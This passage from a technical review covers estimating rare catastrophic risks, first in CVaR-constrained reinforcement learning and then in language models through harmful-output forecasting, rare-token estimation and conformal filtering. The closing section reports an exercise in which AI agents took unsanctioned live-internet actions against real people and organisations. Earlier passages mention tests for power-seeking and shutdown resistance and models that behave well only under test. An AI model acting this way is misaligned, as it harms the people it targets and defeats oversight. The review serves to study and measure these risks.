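They compared the method with several others on three tasks, with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze at $\alpha = 0.9$, the short route crosses a cell whose random reward has a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping, which spreads the CVaR objective over individual steps, earned high returns but missed the safe route in some runs. The quantile method learned the safe route quickly and kept using it.

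In the second task, a spacecraft received a random reward with a standard deviation of 100 if it landed on the right half of the ground. At $\alpha = 0.8$, only the agent trained with the quantile method ended up landing on the left almost every time. The third task was to balance a pole while avoiding a noisy region, and again only the agent trained with this method earned high returns and consistently avoided the region. Luo and Delage do not know whether their quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

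All three tasks make the risk easy to notice. The noisy cell produces a random reward on every visit, so an agent can learn that it is dangerous within a few dozen visits. The experiments show that an agent can learn more efficiently from variable losses, but not that it can learn about losses that almost never occur.

### Exploring under a ceiling

An agent with a CVaR ceiling still learns about returns from all its episodes, so blindness to success should be less severe. But the ceiling can discourage the agent from exploring. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a version of the guarded maze with separate losses. The short route has a loss of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long route always has a loss of 4. The CVaR ceiling is 5 at $\alpha = 0.95$. When the guard appears in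 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean loss of 3.8 and a CVaR of 20, so it violates the ceiling, though it would satisfy the same ceiling on the mean.

An existing method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the losses on the long route and so never explored that route properly. Their alternative, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains several networks to predict losses. Where the predictions differ, usually because data are scarce, the agent explores as if the lower ones were right, and it is similarly optimistic about rewards. ORAC uses these optimistic estimates only to choose actions during training, not to decide whether the final policy meets the ceiling.

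| Guard present | Method | Runs that found the long route | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 308,000 |
| | ORAC | 10 of 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% of episodes | WCSAC | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| | ORAC | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

A third method, which put the ceiling on mean loss, took the short route every time. With ten runs per setting, neither difference in success rates is conclusive alone, but both favour ORAC. Both risk-averse methods also did worse when the guard was rarer. The researchers had already made the maze easier by adding a small reward in a corner to encourage exploration of the long route.

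The benefit was smaller in larger tasks. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a simulated robot has to reach targets or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. In CityLearn, the agent controls a building's heating and cooling and has to store energy for power cuts.

| Task and ceiling | $\alpha$ | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
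| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.75 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.75 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | 0.95 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Both methods exceeded the ceiling in PointButton1 at $\alpha = 0.75$, ORAC by more. ORAC also does not guarantee that the agent will stay under the ceiling during training. It explores by assuming that poorly understood actions are harmless, which is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous on a real road.

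### Constraining VaR because CVaR is too noisy

The CVaR in the robot tasks was an average over the worst half or quarter of episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, consider much stricter levels and argue that the empirical CVaR is then too unstable to train on. They show that its relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true value) grows in proportion to $1/((1-\alpha)N)$ for a batch of $N$ episodes, as does that of its gradient. Counting how often the loss exceeds a limit is no better when such episodes are rare.

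They therefore set a limit $\ell$ on VaR, but estimate only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss, which use the whole batch. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution and any $\ell > \mu$,

$$P(X \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $1-\alpha$ gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} \le \ell.$$

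At $\alpha = 0.98$ the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough for VaR and 2.42 for CVaR. The left-hand side is also the largest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have. A policy that truly satisfies the condition therefore also meets the CVaR ceiling, even though the stated aim is to control VaR.

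Tangri and Calliess named the method Canary and compared it with three other constrained methods at $\alpha = 0.98$, with 30 runs each. CPO limits the counted frequency of violations, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO use CVaR ceilings. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot avoids hazards on the way to a target; and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid with icy tiles.

| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs at or below 2% | Reward |
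|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

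Canary was the most reliable overall, though CVaR-CPO matched its reliability in PointGoal and earned a higher reward. A policy that met its CVaR ceiling could not exceed the limit more than 2% of the time, so when the CVaR methods exceeded it more often, they broke the ceilings they were supposed to enforce.

In two of the tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's final policies also violated its own constraint, the Cantelli condition, in every run. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations from the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Most of these policies still kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 2%, because the inequality is conservative. Assuming a normal distribution would have allowed a far smaller margin, but Tangri and Calliess calculate that it understates the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

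The method's stability depends on losses that occur in many episodes, such as battery use. If only a fraction $f$ of episodes have any loss, the relative variance is proportional to $1/(fN)$. For the plan that loses 10,000 with probability 0.0001, $f$ is 0.0001, so a thousand episodes will usually contain no loss. The estimated mean and standard deviation are then both zero, and the plan passes any positive limit. With the true values, 1 and 100, the left-hand side of the condition at $\alpha = 0.95$ would be 437. Using the whole batch makes the estimate less noisy, but it cannot account for a loss that the batch does not contain.

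### How many episodes an agent needs

Theory can separate the weaknesses of particular algorithms from the difficulty of the problem. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study an agent that optimises CVaR in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They measure regret, which is the total shortfall in CVaR over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. In the hardest environments, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

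$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per episode. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $SA/((1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) cites the same dependence on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ as a lower limit on the data needed. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore requires at least five times as many episodes, for the same reason that $n(1-\alpha)$ acts as the effective sample size when estimating the CVaR of a fixed plan. Wang and colleagues' algorithm achieves this rate if the returns have a suitably continuous distribution. Otherwise their guarantee has $1-\alpha$ outside the square root, and the same increase in $\alpha$ would require 25 times as many episodes.

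Nested CVaR also requires more samples as the tail shrinks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) studies an agent that can draw samples from any state in a simulator. The paper proves that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\alpha)$ when the tail is small. Its algorithm needs a number proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)^2$ in general.

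These results concern CVaR as an objective. Learning under a ceiling also requires finding out whether any policy meets it, so there is no reason to expect it to need less data. The guarantees also assume that the agent trains in the environment where it will be used.

### Catastrophes absent from training

None of these experiments keeps a catastrophe out of training and then introduces it in the test. The guard appears in 10% to 20% of episodes, power cuts affect about 10% of time steps, and the noisy regions are noisy on every visit. McCarthy and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps in the maze, with at most 100 steps per episode, so there were at least 5,000 episodes, and the guard was present in at least about 500 of them. A catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000 per episode would have had a 61% chance of never occurring in 5,000 episodes.

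The guarded maze could easily be made into a test of this kind by removing the guard during training and putting it back afterwards. The short route would then cost 2 in every training episode, well below the ceiling of 5, and would earn more than the long route. An agent that had learned its task perfectly would take the short route, and its CVaR in training would be 2. With the guard back in 10% of episodes, the same policy would have a CVaR of 20. A better gradient or a more stable estimate would make no difference, because the agent would still have no reason to prefer the long route during training.

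The agent would need outside information to pass such a test. The designer could include guards in the simulator because guards exist elsewhere, or forbid the short route outright. In both cases the result is safe because of the designer's knowledge, and the algorithm finds a good policy given that knowledge. Anyone claiming that an agent satisfies a CVaR ceiling should therefore state which catastrophes the training environment contained and how often they occurred.

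Training episodes are also poor evidence about the finished policy, even for catastrophes that the environment contains. The policy changes after every batch, so a million episodes without a catastrophe come from thousands of different policies, most of which the designer has discarded. An agent that learns to avoid a dangerous place stops collecting data about it, and one that wrongly judges a place safe may visit it far more often after training than it did before. The designer therefore has to restart the count of episodes without a catastrophe when training ends, and again after any further learning, as with each new version of a self-driving car's software.

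## Language models and harmful outputs too rare for testing

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and it may then answer billions a day. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to one query in a million. A test of 5,000 queries has a 99.5% chance of producing no dangerous replies, while a billion queries would produce about 1,000. The clean test only rules out rates above about one in 1,700 by the zero-event bound, so as many as 600,000 of the billion replies could still be dangerous.

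Testers of language models have one advantage over testers of cars. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can see those probabilities can work out how likely a particular harmful reply was, even if the model gave a harmless one.

### Forecasts from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the "elicitation probability" of each query, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$, and the aim is to forecast $Q(n)$ for much larger $n$.

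They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it. Extending the line to smaller fractions gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b},$$

where $C$ and $b$ come from the fitted line. Extreme value theory supports a straight line if the scores have a tail index of zero. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they assume it rather than estimate the index.

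For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many queries shrink the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for $Q(10{,}000)$ is $10^{-2.67}$, about 0.2%. Even the best estimate of a slope from ten independent scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope, so the table also gives forecasts for slopes a third lower and a third higher.

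| | Slope as fitted | A third lower | A third higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q(10{,}000)$ | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| $Q(100{,}000)$ | 1.7% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| $Q(1\text{ million})$ | 6.5% | 1.7% | 16% |
| $Q(1\text{ billion})$ | 45% | 16% | 70% |
| Queries with $p$ above 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 3.7 trillion | 1 in 61 million |

The error in the slope changes the forecast for a million queries by a factor of up to four. It changes the forecast frequency of queries that succeed more than half the time by a factor of 40 in one direction and 1,500 in the other.

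### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 or more. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. They forecast three quantities:

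- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of $n$ replies shows the behaviour, with one reply per query.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores and called this the log-normal method. The table converts their reported average errors from powers of ten into factors.

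| Forecast | Test queries | Error, ten highest scores | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 1,000 | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Fitting only the top of the range is better than extrapolating from typical queries. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Accuracy improved with more test queries, and forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

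The main method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but the highest of $n$ values exceeds the true $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time. Measured against 63% instead of 50%, the log-normal method is less biased and the main method overestimates more, though overestimating risk is the better error for a safety test. Jones and colleagues also noticed overestimates in a separate experiment on choosing between two models for writing attack queries, where the error grew with the length of the forecast.

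The forecasts also worked when the tester had to sample replies repeatedly because the probability could not be read directly. With 10,000 queries and at least 100 replies to each, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers varied the developer's instructions to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

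The central assumption behind these forecasts is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both sets. Developers could draw test queries from past use or a small public trial, but attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users find new uses for it. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

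The fit can miss a separate cause of harmful outputs, much as a tail fitted to ordinary losses misses fraud. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always produces a harmful output. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%, as in the earlier example, while the true worst-query risk would probably be 100%.

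Of the three forecasts, $Q(n)$ is the VaR of the elicitation probability at a confidence level of $1-1/n$, behaviour frequency is the kind of probability that a chance constraint limits, and aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure. None is a CVaR, and all three treat every harmful reply as equally bad. A developer could get a CVaR from the aggregate risk by adding a separate estimate of harm, which the forecast does not provide. An aggregate risk of 63% over 500,000 queries implies a mean elicitation probability of about two in a million. If each harmful reply causes a loss of 10,000, the CVaR per reply at $\alpha = 0.95$ is $0.000002 \times 10{,}000/0.05 = 0.4$.

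### Estimating one very small probability

Aggregate risk can depend on elicitation probabilities too small to measure by repeated sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities in a setting simple enough to check the estimates. Three small models, with one, two and four layers, received random strings of tokens, and each method estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

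They estimated the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion strings of each type through each model. Even with this many samples, the estimates are rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times, giving a relative error of nearly 50%.

They compared four methods. Two used importance sampling to draw input strings that made the target token more likely. One chose each token in the string separately, and the other allowed for interactions between tokens. The remaining two methods extrapolated from values computed inside the model. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), took the model's activations just before it scored the possible next tokens and split each set into a part that pointed towards the target and a remainder. It then paired every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 runs yielded 4.3 billion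 artificial samples, on the assumption that the two parts were independent. The other extrapolation method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling did best. The version that chose tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the version that allowed for interactions between tokens did so on the larger ones. QLD came next, and the normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

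Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. One application they suggest is detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Their experiments were far from this application, covering only single tokens and strings of independent tokens. A developer could block a single worrying token, but the more serious behaviours involve long replies or sequences of actions.

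The ranking also depended on a correction that testers could not use in practice. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite penalty under Wu and Hilton's measure of error, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a measure that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment.

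They also adapted multilevel splitting to the model's activations, using levels that measure how close the target token is to ranking first. To keep the copied activations realistic, they used a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real ones. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

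When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, QLD scored better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. A tester checking a model against a ceiling faces a similar trade-off, since an underestimate can lead the tester to approve an unsafe model and an overestimate can lead them to reject a safe one. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates to the fitted distribution of activations, whose tails did not match the real ones. Using the model's internal activations therefore still requires an assumption about the tail.

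Other researchers have moved on to complete replies. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues, who altered a model's activations to make harmful replies common, then used importance sampling with the altered model. This method needed far fewer samples than ordinary testing. It could also reduce the computation needed for the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which require an elicitation probability for every test query.

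### A CVaR ceiling on the score of a reply

A developer can also apply a CVaR ceiling by filtering the model's replies. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people can rate how harmful a reply is, but that having them rate every reply is too slow and expensive. An automatic scorer rates every reply instead, and may disagree with people. The developer has to find a cut-off on the automatic score that keeps the CVaR of the human score below the ceiling.

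The method uses a calibration set, a sample of prompts whose candidate replies have both scores. For a given cut-off, the loss for each prompt is the worst human score among the replies that pass, or zero if none do and the model declines to answer. Raising the cut-off can only add replies, so the loss never falls. The developer calculates the empirical CVaR at each cut-off, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the highest cut-off at which this upper limit is below the ceiling both there and at every lower cut-off. If the ceiling is 0.25 and the upper limits at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30, the developer chooses 0.2.

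The true CVaR of the human score is then at or below the ceiling with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires scores within a known range, a continuous distribution of losses, and calibration prompts drawn independently from the same distribution as later ones. It holds regardless of how the language model works or how well the automatic scorer agrees with people. Chen and colleagues introduce the method as having a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem for their main version holds only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. They also test two more conservative versions whose guarantees hold for finite samples.

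The experiment used 10,000 prompts, 6,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and generated 40 replies to each with LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The losses were toxicity scores from 0 to 1, with ceilings between 0.15 and 0.35 and confidence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The experiment used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of that classifier retrained on a biased sample as the automatic scorer.

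All three versions kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the ceiling. The main version came closest to the ceiling, so it rejected fewer replies and cost the least to run. The cost also fell as the two scorers agreed more closely, because a developer with a poor automatic scorer must use a stricter cut-off and reject many harmless replies.

To save computation, Chen and colleagues suggest generating replies one at a time until one passes. The guarantee strictly covers only a model that declines when none of its candidate replies pass. A model that keeps trying will eventually answer some prompts that had a loss of zero in calibration.

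At a confidence level of 0.9, the tail of the calibration set contains 600 prompts, which is plenty for ordinary toxicity. But if the model gave a catastrophic reply to one prompt in 10,000, there would be a 55% chance that the set contained no such reply. These replies could also score no more than 1, so they would add at most $0.0001 \times 1/0.1 = 0.001$ to the true CVaR, which is very little compared with a ceiling of 0.15. If the scale allowed a loss of 10,000 for each such reply, they would add 10 to the CVaR, but the margin for sampling error would then have to cover losses of that size too.

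*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) drops the assumption that prompts keep coming from the same distribution. Its method updates the controls as losses occur, and its guarantee covers data that change over time or that an adversary selects. Because the method can respond to a loss only after it has happened, it suits frequent, moderate losses but not losses where a single occurrence is unacceptable.

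### Ceilings during fine-tuning

Filtering does not change the model, but fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, could make it less likely to produce harmful replies. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) combines the two by accounting for the CVaR control during training, and reports significantly better performance than adding the control only afterwards. The control's guarantee applies only if losses rise steadily with the control setting and the order of the data does not matter. The paper names language models as a promising application but reports no tests on them.

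The training method from the previous section could in principle apply a CVaR ceiling to a language model by treating each prompt and its reply as an episode. But with 512 replies per batch, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear in only about one batch in 200, so the multiplier would again be erratic.

Wu and Hilton propose adjusting a model's parameters to lower the estimated probability of a behaviour. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. With a method like QLD, developers would not need to find such inputs. However, the estimate may fall by more than the true probability does, as can happen when an investor chooses a portfolio by its empirical CVaR.

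### Ten runs out of 122

Testing a model as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, produces even fewer observations because each run takes so long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an unusually detailed count in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the rate, assuming independent runs.

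| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate partly reflects how often AISI ran each model, so the separate rows are more informative. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. If the 122 runs were equivalent to only 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to about 3–18%.

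The count of ten runs helps little in estimating a CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail contains 6.1 runs, all among those ten. AISI found no real-world harm from them, so if the loss is the harm done, the empirical CVaR is zero. If the loss is the harm that might have been done, someone has to assign a number to each run. Suppose the worst run scores 10 and the other nine score 1 each. The CVaR is then $(10 + 5.1)/6.1$, or about 2.5. If the worst run scores 1,000 instead, the CVaR is about 165, although the count is still ten.

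The failure of the most serious attempts is also weak evidence that later ones would fail. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

The rate in ordinary use could be very different. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and the models are not commercially available in that configuration. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. If the rate in ordinary use were a million times lower than in the exercise, a billion tasks would still produce about 80 cases, but we cannot calculate from the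 122 runs whether a million is the right factor.
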